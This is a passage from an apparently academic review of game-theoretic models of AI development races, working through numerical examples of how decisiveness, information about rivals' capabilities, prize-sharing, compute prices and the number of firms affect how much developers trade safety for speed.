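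With probability p, an unsafe developer loses everything it has earned. It may also be caught in any round and earn nothing from that round. Han and colleagues simulate a population in which developers tend to imitate whoever is earning more, rather than solving for an equilibrium among perfectly rational players.

In one of their cases, the final prize is 10,000, the race has 100 steps and the market is worth 4 per round. The prize amounts to 100 per step, so it matters far more than the market. Two unsafe developers share the prize just as two safe ones do, but they finish v times as fast and keep their earnings with probability 1 − p. Developers as a group therefore do better with safety if p is above 1 − 1/v.

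Imitation favors safety only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v). The threshold comes from comparing earnings from the prize per unit of time, with the whole prize at speed 1 counted as 1. A safe developer earns 1/2 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one, for a total of 1/2. An unsafe developer earns (1 − p)v against a safe rival and (1 − p)v/2 against an unsafe one, for a total of 3(1 − p)v/2. Imitation favors safety when the safe developer's total is larger, which gives the threshold.

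With v = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers would earn more if they all developed safely, yet unsafe development spreads. Han and colleagues warn that regulation below 33% would reduce welfare, but they count only the developers' own payoffs as welfare.

The safe developer has zero chance of beating an unsafe rival in this calculation because of the all-pay form. If each developer's chance of winning were instead proportional to its speed, the safe developer would win 40% of these races, and the upper threshold would fall from 78% to 45%. The lower threshold would stay at 33%, so most of the range in which Han and colleagues see a need for regulation would disappear.

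Two of their other findings also depend on a safe developer winning nothing against an unsafe one. With five developers, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a group of five is more likely to include an unsafe developer that takes the whole prize. The thresholds do not change if an unsafe developer's setback also destroys its rivals' earnings, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize.

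When the race has a million steps, the final prize is worth only 0.01 per step, so market earnings outweigh it. Safe development then usually spreads, and the problem can reverse: developers stay safe when they would earn more by taking risks. The chance of being caught becomes important in this case, and speed stops mattering.

In these simulations any developer can meet any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, instead place developers in networks that determine who competes with whom. A regular grid changes the results little, but unsafe development becomes much less common in networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few.

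The experiments in *Humans Are More Diverse* and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) use a similar race. Only a company that wins or ties risks a setback, so a company that loses faces no penalty for developing unsafely. The same is true of the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### When the size of the disaster drops out

In the model of Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two developers decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all human cognitive work. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I and wins a prize V, of which a share h goes to the follower. The system works with probability s, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it fails, both developers suffer a loss D. The payoffs are

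first: (1 − h)sV − (1 − s)D − I
second: hsV − (1 − s)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2h)s), however large D is.

Suppose the follower gets nothing, s is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 200. Going first is then better than going second when V exceeds 12.5, but its payoff is positive only when V exceeds 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At V = 50, for example, going first yields −10 and going second yields −40. Increasing D to 300 leaves the lower limit at 12.5 and raises the upper limit to 87.5, so a worse disaster widens the region.

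This result depends on the rival deploying if the developer doesn't. If neither deploys, both get 0, which is better than −10. Tan argues that the race is already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers choose before the race starts and can sustain mutual restraint if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan also derives his thresholds by comparing payoffs at a single moment, and he leaves the best time to deploy for later work.

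The cancellation also requires the two systems to be equally safe, as they are in Tan's basic model, where going first changes who gets the prize but not the risk. In the race of Armstrong and colleagues, the laggard can overtake only by replacing the leader's system with a less safe one, so it has to weigh the extra risk. A worse disaster makes a rival's safe success look better by comparison, which lowers e, raises Δ/e and makes the leader more careful.

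Tan also considers developers who believe their own system is the safer one, which brings D back into the calculation. If a developer puts its own s at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, going first saves it an expected 0.1 × 200 = 20. This exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so it would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from going first. By the same formula, a developer that knows its system is less safe has a reason to let the rival go first.

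### Sharing the prize

Giving the follower a larger share raises the value at which Tan's developers rush to deploy. In the example, a planner who counted both developers' losses would wait until V reached 112.5. A follower's share of 44% raises the developers' threshold to the same value, and with an equal split neither gains by going first. Tan also proposes fining unsafe deployment, but the fine would have to be twice the cost of the disaster, and he concedes that no developer could post that much as collateral for a global catastrophe.

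*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds prize-sharing to the race of Armstrong and colleagues. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to donate a share τ of any extremely large profits from AI. The parameter g measures how little a developer values the donated money, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause reduces enmity from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τg), because the loser now misses out on less.

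With a public lead of 0.2 and enmity e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. If both developers pledge half the windfall and g is 0.4, enmity falls to 0.31 and the leader's safety rises to 0.64. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.51 and the laggard's from 0.20 to 0.35. A pledge of about 71% is enough for total safety and raises the payoffs further, to 0.71 and 0.57. The leader gains despite giving away most of the prize because it is now certain to survive to collect the rest.

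Bova and colleagues find that developers gain most from a clause when the race is most dangerous. They suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no one is bound alone. A winner with a powerful enough system might still be able to ignore its promise, which is a harder problem.

These gains also depend on the gap between the developers. The leader's safety is Δ/e, so if the two are equal, it is zero for any positive enmity, and no pledge short of the entire windfall makes the race safer. Under the difference form, two equal developers choose a safety level of 2/(em), and even a small pledge makes them more careful unless they are already at total safety.

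## Lottery and ratio-form races

Economists usually begin with a contest in which effort costs money and safety plays no role. In an all-pay auction, two equal bidders together spend the full value of the prize on average. They can spend much less if luck also helps decide the winner.

### What rivals spend when effort is costly

Suppose N contestants compete for a prize V. Each chooses an effort k at a cost of 1 per unit, and the ratio form turns their efforts into chances of winning.

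If everyone chooses the same k, a contestant that adds a tiny amount ε pays ε more. Its chance of winning rises by ε × r(N − 1)/(kN²), using the slope of the ratio form at a tie. At an equilibrium the extra chance multiplied by V equals the extra cost, which gives

k = V × r(N − 1)/N².

With a prize of 100 and r = 1, two contestants spend 25 each, three spend 22.2 each and five spend 16 each. Each contestant spends less as rivals enter, but total spending rises from 50 to 66.7 and then 80.

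Contestants spend more when the contest is more decisive. At r = 2, two contestants spend 50 each and expect no profit. At r = 3, the formula gives 75 each, so each would expect to lose 25 and could do better by spending nothing. But if one spends nothing, the other needs only a token effort to win, and the first would then gain by competing again. No fixed pair of efforts is stable, so the contestants have to randomize their efforts, as bidders in an all-pay auction do with their bids.

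Each contestant's expected profit is V × (N − r(N − 1))/N², which becomes negative when r exceeds N/(N − 1). This limit is 2 for two contestants, 1.5 for three and 1.25 for five. Above it, there is no equilibrium in which all N contestants choose the same fixed effort, but some may drop out. For example, with five contestants and r = 1.5, three can spend V/3 each while the other two stay out.

The limit applies to races in which developers pay for chips and staff as well as giving up safety. The lottery form stays below the limit for any number of developers, which makes it convenient for models of these races. The limit doesn't apply when developers give up only safety. The race solved earlier, for example, had a stable safety level of 0.25 at r = 6, because a developer that loses is no worse off for having reduced safety.

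### From arrival dates to chances of winning

The lottery form also follows from a simple model of research. Suppose a developer with performance k has a probability of k × dt of succeeding in any short interval dt, however long it has already worked. Its time to success then follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/k.

Two developers are very unlikely to succeed in the same short interval. If one of them succeeds in a given interval, it is developer 1 with probability k₁/(k₁ + k₂). This probability is the same in every interval, so it is also developer 1's chance of winning the race.

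In *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024), Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang trace this derivation to Glenn Loury's 1979 model of firms racing for a patent. In 2003, Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe showed when such patent races are strategically equivalent to rent-seeking contests and to contests for the best idea, so that a result about one kind of contest also holds for the others.

Suppose one developer has a 3% chance of success each month and its rival has a 2% chance. The stronger developer wins 60% of the time, and the first success comes after about 20 months on average. If both monthly chances double, the odds of winning stay the same, but the average wait falls to about 10 months. The contest success function does not capture this change, although losing ten months could matter a great deal for safety research.

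The exponential distribution is also memoryless, so a developer that has worked for three years without success is no closer to it than one that started yesterday. We can relax this assumption by letting the chance of success grow in proportion to t^(r − 1), where t is the time already spent. If we also assume that a developer with twice the performance needs half the time, we get the ratio form with exponent r. A higher exponent therefore suits research that depends more on accumulated work and less on a lucky breakthrough.

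Drugov and colleagues also add a deadline, after which a discovery earns nothing. Each developer's chance of winning is then its share of total effort multiplied by the chance that anyone finishes in time. When two firms compete for a prize of 100, the deadline that produces the most effort raises each firm's effort from 25 to 28.4, but leaves a 13.5% chance that neither finishes in time.

### Performance bought with compute

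Jensen and colleagues combine the lottery form with costly effort. Each developer buys computing power, or compute, at a price c. It uses an amount X_k for performance and X_s for safety. If s is the probability that a developer does not cause a disaster, the two production functions are

k = B × X_k^β

s/(1 − s) = A × X_s^α / k^θ.

The constants B and A measure how productive a developer is at each task. The exponents β and α measure how quickly performance and safety grow with compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is negative, better performance makes a system easier to keep safe.

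When each of two developers carries an independent risk, developer 1's expected payoff is

u₁ = s₁s₂p₁ − (1 − s₁s₂)d − c(X_k + X_s),

where p₁ is its share of total performance and d is its loss from a disaster. The prize is worth 1, and a developer that loses safely gets nothing from it.

Jensen and colleagues chose power laws because experiments had found that neural network performance grows roughly as a power of compute, but they had less evidence that safety does.

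For identical developers, they find that dearer compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if

θ > α/β.

An example shows where this threshold comes from. If α and β are 0.5 and compute for both safety and performance quadruples, performance doubles. The extra safety compute doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster, but the higher performance divides them by 2^θ. If θ = 2, the odds halve, so cheap compute makes the race more dangerous. If θ = 0.5, the odds rise by 41%, so cheap compute makes it safer. At θ = 1, the two effects cancel.

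The threshold is the same for every exponent in the ratio form. A 1% rise in performance improves the odds of winning by the same percentage whether performance is high or low, so at θ = α/β a change in the price affects neither the division of compute nor the level of safety.

Under the difference form, a 1% rise is worth more when performance is already high, because it creates a larger gap. Cheaper compute then shifts spending toward performance, even at θ = α/β. Jensen and colleagues do not solve this case, but we can put the difference form into their model. Take two developers with α = β = 0.5, θ = 1, A = 20, B = 1 and d = 0:

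| Price of compute | Lottery: safety, disaster | Difference (m = 4): safety, disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 0.906, 17.9% | 0.906, 17.9% |
| 0.67 | 0.906, 17.9% | 0.880, 22.6% |

Halving the price of compute has no effect under the lottery form but raises the risk under the difference form. A government deciding whether to make compute more expensive would therefore need to know whether an advantage in the race depends on the ratio or the difference between competitors' performance, as well as how safety and performance scale.

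### Subsidizing one developer

Jensen and colleagues find that if developers can pay different prices, a large enough subsidy to one of them can make a disaster as unlikely as desired, provided that d is positive. The subsidized developer gets so far ahead that its rivals can barely compete, and it can then spend its cheap compute on safety. The rivals have so little chance of winning the prize that only fear of the disaster itself can keep them careful.

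Unless θ is low, subsidizing one developer's compute raises the risk at first and lowers it only when the subsidy is large. The favorable result also assumes that performance affects who wins but not how much the prize is worth. A developer that values performance for its own sake might keep using cheap compute to go faster.

Jensen and colleagues examine whom a government should help when it can afford only a moderate subsidy. In their model, one of two developers gets twice as much performance from the same compute, and the subsidy halves the price of compute for one or both. If safety becomes much harder as performance rises, subsidizing the more productive developer is safer than subsidizing its rival, because a wider lead relieves the pressure on the likely winner. But at the highest values of θ they plot, giving no subsidy is safer still.

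If θ is low and both developers carry independent risks, helping the less productive one is better. Both are already willing to invest in safety, and subsidizing the stronger developer would push the weaker one to cut corners on safety. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more productive developer is better whenever θ is above −1.

The model only sometimes supports the intuition that a government should help the more safety-conscious developer. In one version, safety-conscious means believing that safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping this developer is better when its rival is sufficiently overconfident. When their beliefs differ less, helping the rival can be safer. When risks are independent, even a large difference in beliefs does not guarantee that helping the more safety-conscious developer is better.

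Jensen and colleagues also consider a developer that is more cautious than its rival because it would lose more in a disaster. For many parameter values, it is then better to subsidize the rival. The rival responds more strongly to competition and compromises more on safety when it falls behind, so giving it a comfortable lead can bring a larger improvement in its safety.

These findings come from a computer search that repeatedly adjusts each developer's spending to be the best response to the others' until no developer would gain by changing. Jensen and colleagues tested each claim at many combinations of parameters and describe them as robust observations, not mathematical proofs. Developers cannot enter or leave the race, which limits what the model can show about subsidies large enough to drive out a competitor.

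### More firms sharing the same resources

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety, so it cannot buy more compute. According to an abstract of an earlier version, *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), firms have random completion times, speed affects who finishes first, and the first to finish gets the prize unless a catastrophe occurs. The probability of catastrophe depends on the winner's ratio of speed to safety.

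Random completion times produce the lottery form if they are exponentially distributed and each firm's rate of success is proportional to its speed, as in Loury's patent race. Under other assumptions, they can produce a different CSF.

A stripped-down race with these features is simple to solve. It is not the published model, but it reproduces that model's main results. Let N firms divide a fixed pool of resources equally, and let each put a share a of its part into speed. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total speed. If it wins, the probability of catastrophe equals its own a, so a firm that puts 20% of its resources into speed creates a 20% risk. A safe winner receives 1, and a catastrophe costs every firm 1. At the equilibrium,

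a = (N − 1)/(3N − 1).

| Firms | Share put into speed, and probability of catastrophe | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 28.6% | −0.14 |

Adding firms raises total speed and the probability of catastrophe, consistent with what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call fragmentation. A firm with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less reason to be careful, as in the earlier race where only the winner could cause a disaster.

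The risk would rise even if each new firm brought its own resources, because it depends only on how firms divide what they have.

With three firms, the expected payoff in the simplified race is exactly zero, so three is the critical market size. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size in their model. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI when the market is smaller than this, but when it is larger they still race even though they expect a net loss.

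A firm can rationally keep racing at an expected loss because it would still suffer if it left and a rival caused a catastrophe. In the five-firm race, if the other four continue at the same pace, a firm's expected payoff is −0.29 if it leaves and −0.14 if it races. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda uses this reasoning to explain why company leaders can warn about AI while spending heavily to develop it.

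The critical market size depends on how decisive the contest is. It falls from three to two when the ratio form with r = 2 replaces the lottery form. Two firms then put a third of their resources into speed and expect to gain nothing, so an industry that looks profitable under the lottery form can just break even under a more decisive one.

#### Resources and commitments

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but lowers the risk in races below the critical size and raises it in races above that size. The simplified race gives the same result once firms care about timing. If they discount later gains and losses at a rate equal to a fifth of the speed each could reach by abandoning safety, doubling every firm's resources lowers the probability of catastrophe from 22.1% to 21.4% with two firms. It leaves the probability at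 25% with three firms and raises it from 28.0% to 28.2% with five.

With two firms, AGI has a positive expected value, so impatience makes them hurry. Extra resources bring AGI closer, so the firms gain less from hurrying and have more room for safety. With five firms, AGI has a negative expected value, so they would rather delay it. Extra resources shorten the delay and weaken this restraint. The changes are small in this example, but they show why limiting compute could help in a crowded industry and do harm in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

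A firm can also gain by promising to go slower, if rivals believe the promise. In the two-firm race without discounting, suppose one firm commits to putting only 10% of its resources into speed instead of 20%. The rival's best response is to cut its share to 15.5%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 20% to 13.3%. The committed firm wins only 39% of the time, but its expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.22, and its rival's rises to 0.38.

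If both firms put 10% into speed, the probability would fall to 10%. Gan also finds, using a difference form, that when one lab slows down, its rivals slow down by less. He adds that their response depends on how the prize works, and that they may not slow down at all.

Firms in these calculations choose their speed once. As *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes, the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is also static, so it cannot show whether a firm would keep such a promise after seeing a rival pull ahead.

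### When the least restrained developer sets the risk

Polborn uses the ratio form with an adjustable exponent r and assumes that every developer will have a competing system, regardless of who is ahead. Each developer chooses how powerful to let its system become. If the most powerful system crosses an unknown threshold, a catastrophe occurs and every developer loses 1. Otherwise, one developer wins a prize worth π and the rest get 0.

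π measures how much danger a developer will accept to win. At π = 1, a developer would be willing to trade safety without the prize for a coin toss between the prize and a catastrophe. Polborn argues that almost anyone would refuse this gamble. He mostly considers lower values, and his numerical example uses π = 0.1, which corresponds to an enmity of about 0.09.

In any equilibrium where developers don't randomize, they all choose the same power, because a developer below the maximum could improve its chance of winning by catching up without adding to the risk. The most eager developer therefore determines the level that the others match. With two developers and r = 3, the safest equilibrium has a catastrophe risk of 0.7% if both have π = 0.01. If one of them has π = 0.1 instead, the risk rises to 6.7%, even though the other developer's values have not changed.

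### Deriving the catastrophe formula

Suppose the risk P rises in proportion to the power k of the strongest system, so P = γk, where γ is the risk per unit of power. All N developers start with systems of the same power k, and one considers raising its own system's power by 1%.

This raises its chance of winning by about r(N − 1)/N² percentage points. The gain counts only if no catastrophe occurs, so its value is proportional to

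(1 − P) × π × r(N − 1)/N².

The same step raises the risk by 1% of P. If a catastrophe follows, the developer suffers the loss of 1 and also forgoes its average share of the prize, π/N. The cost is therefore proportional to

P × (1 + π/N).

Setting the gain and the cost equal gives

P/(1 − P) = rπ(N − 1)/(N(N + π)).

With two developers and π = 0.1, the right-hand side is r/42. The risk of catastrophe is 6.7% at r = 3 and 41.7% at r = 30. The developers fear catastrophe ten times as much as they value winning, but they still accept a large risk of it when the contest is decisive enough. If systems built without restraint carried a 50% risk, developers would abandon all restraint once r reached 42.

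Polborn finds that two is the most dangerous number of developers when π is at most 1. A single developer has no rival to beat, so it would accept no risk. Beyond two, additional competitors reduce the danger because the gain shrinks faster than the cost. With π = 0.1, going from two developers to ten lowers the factor (N − 1)/N² in the gain from 0.25 to 0.09, but lowers the factor 1 + π/N in the cost only from 1.05 to 1.01.

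### When small steps are the wrong test

The formula tests only whether a developer would gain from a tiny increase in power. At an equilibrium, a developer must not gain from larger increases either. Polborn also states this full condition, but his formula and his proof that two developers are the worst case use only the condition for tiny increases.

With ten developers, r = 30 and π = 0.1, the formula gives a risk of 21.1%, and each developer has an expected payoff of −0.203. If one developer raises its power by 10%, the risk rises to 23.2%, but that developer's chance of winning rises from 10% to 66%. Its expected payoff improves to −0.181, so the formula's solution is not an equilibrium.

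A 1% increase is less tempting because it raises the chance of winning to only 13%. With ten tied developers, a small lead helps a little, and extending it helps more, until one developer is well ahead of the other nine. With only one rival, a developer gains most from the first small lead, so the formula holds for two developers.

The next table shows the lowest risk at which, under the full condition, no increase of any size would benefit a developer. It assumes that π = 0.1 and that developers can build systems powerful enough to make these increases.

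| Developers | Formula (r = 3) | Full condition (r = 3) | Formula (r = 30) | Full condition (r = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |

In every column, risk is highest with two developers. When the contest is decisive, however, adding developers reduces risk much less than the formula implies. With 100 developers and r = 30, the formula gives a risk of 2.9%, while the full condition gives about 25%.

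These figures describe only the safest of many equilibria, as in the earlier race where the least careful developer set the risk. Polborn relies on Hirshleifer's argument that people naturally coordinate on the best outcome in such situations, and adds that they would reach it if they moved one after another. If developers expect each other to be reckless, the actual risk could be much higher than any figure in the table.

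### The same race with the difference form

Polborn does not solve his race under the difference form, but the derivation needs only one change. For two developers, one extra unit of power raises the chance of winning by m/4 at a tie, whatever power they already have. The gain is (1 − P)πm/4 and the cost is γ(1 + π/2). With π = 0.1, the safest equilibrium has a risk of

P = max(0, 1 − 42γ/m).

If m is at most 42γ, the developers can settle on zero risk. Under the ratio form, they cannot do so for any positive r, just as two developers with a capability of 1 could not settle on total safety.

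The difference form also makes the risk much more sensitive to decisiveness. If γ = 0.1, each unit of power adds 10 percentage points of risk. Then m = 4.5 gives the same 6.7% risk as r = 3, and m = 7.2 gives the same 41.7% risk as r = 30. Raising the risk from 6.7% to 41.7% therefore takes a tenfold increase in the exponent r but only a 60% increase in m. The risk is zero when m is 4.2 or below.

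Polborn's conclusion about the number of developers still holds in this example when the form changes. With γ = 0.1 and m = 7.2, the full condition gives a risk that falls from 41.7% for two developers to 39.5% for three, 34.1% for five and 24.6% for ten.

However, his model gives a different result for safer technology. If engineers halve γ, a system of any given power is half as dangerous. Under the ratio form, two developers double their systems' power and the risk stays the same, because γ does not appear in the formula. Under the difference form with m = 7.2, the risk rises from 41.7% to 70.8%. Each extra unit of power now adds less risk but brings the same advantage, so developers keep adding power until a catastrophe is so likely that winning is hardly worth pursuing.

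The risk rises to 70.8% only if developers build systems more than three times as powerful as before, so a limit on power would keep it lower. If no developer could build a system with power above 10, halving γ would raise the risk to 50%. With a limit at the original level of about 4.2, halving γ would halve the risk to 20.8%, as the engineers intended.

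## Difference-form races with hidden or public capabilities

In the model that Emery-Xu and colleagues published online in 2023 in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, two states compete for a dangerous military technology such as powerful AI or a new biological weapon. The model uses the race of Armstrong and colleagues with the difference form, so it approaches the all-pay race as decisiveness m grows.

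Emery-Xu and colleagues associate a low m with research that requires searching through many ideas to find one that works. A high m fits a technology that improves on an existing one, so more resources predictably bring more progress.

In a forum post summarizing the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager apply it to AI companies. Leading labs had regularly published their results while still investing in safety, although the all-pay model predicts that close rivals who know each other's capabilities will cut corners. They argue that the labs did so because, when research is even moderately uncertain, a small lead isn't worth the extra risk of an accident. Low enmity between the labs would also explain this.

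### Three information cases

As in the all-pay race, capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. Let F(x) be the chance that a developer with capability x beats a randomly drawn rival when both choose the same safety level. For μ = 1.44 and m = 6, F is 0.08 for the weakest possible developer and 0.92 for the strongest.

If neither developer knows any capability, including its own, both choose

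s = μ / (2e[F(μ) − F(0)]),

or total safety if this exceeds 1. With e = 0.9, the formula gives 0.95. Neither knows whether it is ahead or far behind, so a small cut in safety has little effect on its expected chance of winning.

If each developer knows only its own capability, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the solution as

s(x) = ∫F(c)^e dc / F(x)^e,

again with a maximum of 1, where the integral runs over all values of c up to x. Stronger developers choose more safety, because they will probably win and can afford to give up some performance.

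If both capabilities are public, each developer responds to the gap between them. Setting the cost of a small cut in safety equal to the gain gives

s₁ − (1 − e)s₂ = 1/(m × p₂) and s₂ − (1 − e)s₁ = 1/(m × p₁).

Solving these equations numerically for m = 6 and e = 0.9 gives:

| Capability gap | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
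| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 80% | 25% |
| 1.22 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 95% | 4% |

Public information therefore leads developers to cut corners when they are close in capability, but makes a leader careful when it is far ahead. The follower in the table becomes slightly less careful as the gap widens, but also much less likely to win.

### Decisiveness and danger

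Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They prove that when neither developer knows any capability, or each knows only its own, the risk rises with decisiveness, m, whenever the risk is above zero. When m is low enough, the risk is zero and may stay at zero after a small increase in m.

For public capabilities, they prove only that the risk is higher in the limit of very large m than near m = 0. The slight fall in risk at very high m, described earlier, also appears when we solve the race for μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. The risk is 44% at m = 6 and about 55% at m = 20, but 49% in the all-pay limit.

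Roussel and colleagues find a related effect in their model of states that either pause or race. Raising technological uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2, which lowers m from 10 to 5, makes a pause rational under a wider range of conditions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as a historical example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, American officials could forecast how long the remaining work would take. Spending on the Manhattan Project rose, reaching 0.4% of US GDP in 1944, and the project went ahead with its first test although some physicists still worried that it could ignite the atmosphere. Both are consistent with rising decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which raised the cost of losing to Germany, so the case cannot separate the effect of m from that of e.

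### The published reversal

Armstrong and colleagues found that making capabilities public can increase risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that this happens only in highly decisive races. In their main example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, private information is riskier until m reaches 6, above which public information is riskier.

Their explanation starts with a very decisive race. Under public information, the danger comes from close rivals, and the chance of a close match falls in proportion to 1/μ as capabilities spread out. Under private information, the danger comes from weak developers. A weak developer wins such a race only if its rival is weak too, and the chance that both are weak falls in proportion to 1/μ². Public information is therefore riskier if capabilities vary enough.

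When luck plays a larger part (a lower m), close rivals who know they are close gain much less from a small cut in safety, so both quickly become more careful. Under private information, a developer has to consider rivals of every possible strength, most of them not close to its own. A fall in m therefore changes its incentives less, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect its safety to rise more slowly. They conclude that if m falls far enough, public information becomes safer than private information.

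They offer four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private capabilities | South Africa's nuclear program: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| Public capabilities | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In the missile race, the Soviet Union exaggerated its progress, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States, believing it was behind, sped up its own program. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented the buildup. In the space race, by contrast, the public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and it launched its own first satellite four months later.

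These cases show that both effects are plausible. They do not test the reversal, which would require comparing races with different levels of decisiveness. The missile race also involved a mistaken belief, whereas developers in the model know the true distribution of their rivals' capabilities.

### Does the reversal survive a direct solution?

The private-information formula has a problem that affects this result. When μ is close to zero, both developers have almost the same capability and know it, so information about capabilities makes no difference and all three cases should give the same safety level. With e = 1 and m = 4, the no-information and public-information formulas both give 0.50, but the private-information formula gives 0.35.

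The lower figure is not an equilibrium. If both developers choose 0.35, each has an expected payoff of 0.173. If one raises its safety to 0.42, it wins only 43% of the time, but its payoff rises to 0.179.

The formula takes the private-information solution of the all-pay race and replaces the rival's capability with its capability plus luck. This assumes the rival knows its luck when it chooses its safety level. But in the race that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, luck affects the result only after both developers have chosen their safety levels.

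We can avoid the formula by finding, numerically, the safety level that maximizes each developer's expected payoff against a rival following the same rule. The table gives the probability of disaster for the main example, μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9:

| Decisiveness | No information | Private, published formula | Private, solved directly | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 3 | 0% | 28% | 13% | 18% |
| m = 6 | 5% | 43% | 35% | 44% |
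| All-pay limit | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

The published formula reproduces the reversal, with private information riskier than public information at m = 3 and the two almost equally risky at m = 6. In the direct solution, private information is safer at both values. The formula overstates how reckless developers are when luck matters, by enough to change which kind of information is riskier.

The two risks converge in the all-pay limit because of the value of μ. With e = 0.9, public information is riskier in that limit if μ is above 1.44, according to the exact risks derived by Armstrong and colleagues. Emery-Xu and colleagues print a condition that would put this threshold at 2.84, which does not match those risks.

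For smaller μ, the reversal can go the other way. With μ = 1 and e = 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information in the noisy race and slightly safer in the decisive one. The direct solution at m = 6 gives a risk of about 47% under private information and 52% under public information. In the all-pay limit, the risks are 65% and 63%, respectively.

Decisiveness can therefore change whether hidden or public capabilities are riskier, but these examples do not support the published rule that disclosure is safer in noisy races. The rule matters for policy because Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend openness about capabilities early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and suggest that secrecy is safer near the end.

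*Cooperating against Catastrophe* offers another argument for disclosure. Its firms respond to each other over time, and a firm that can hide its progress until deployment can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. The race that Emery-Xu and colleagues study does not have this effect, because both developers choose their safety only once.

### When the loser's safety also counts

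Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the losing developer contribute to the risk, for example by testing a dangerous system before the race ends. They weight the winner's safety by w, which is between one half and 1, and the loser's by 1 − w.

When nobody knows any capability, the safety formula becomes

s = μ[w + (1 − w)(1 − e)] / (2e[F(μ) − F(0)]).

With μ = 1.44, e = 0.9 and m = 6, reducing w from 1 to 0.5 lowers safety from 0.95 to 0.52, which raises the risk of disaster from 5% to 48%. Each developer bears the whole burden of its caution, while its rival gets more of the benefit.

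In their simulations with public capabilities, risk rises steadily as the loser's weight increases, at both m = 5 and m = 10. Risk also becomes more sensitive to enmity. In a decisive race where both developers contribute almost equally to safety, even low enmity can bring the risk close to its maximum.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a second effect under private information. If enmity is below 1, a weak developer becomes more careful because its safety matters even when it loses. Moderately strong developers then take the most risk, and they are more likely to win. In the forum post, Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that policymakers pay more attention to highly capable developers if losers can also cause disasters. This advice is less certain than the result for no information, because the private-information solution extends the formula that failed the check above.

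The weighted average is also a strong assumption. If each developer creates an independent risk, giving the loser a role can increase safety, as it did in the earlier lottery-form example.

A final extension lets states differ in how much they fear a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may fear disaster more than autocracies do. If so, a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because the autocracy accepts more risk, which makes the race harder to win.

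### Why they chose the difference form

Emery-Xu and colleagues choose the difference form over other CSFs that allow for luck because the size of a capability gap should matter. They note that scientists in the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons program favored speed partly because they feared a rival could catch up.

Fear of a rival catching up is a good reason to reject a contest success function in which the gap between competitors has no effect. It does not favor the difference form over the ratio form, because a larger lead raises the chance of winning under both.

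The difference form is also convenient for finding explicit solutions because it can be derived by adding random luck to performance. If each developer's luck is drawn from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the developer with the higher total wins with exactly the probability given by the difference form. But adding the same kind of luck to the logarithm of performance gives the ratio form, so this derivation method does not require the difference form.

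The ratio form does not work in this race when performance is negative, which can happen because safety is subtracted from capability. In the direct solution at m = 6, for instance, a developer with capability 0 chooses a safety level of 0.27, so its performance is −0.27.

This matters less for AI if safety takes a fixed fraction of performance, which is the more natural assumption for developers that divide their computing power. Performance then stays positive unless a developer stops competing, so the ratio form works.

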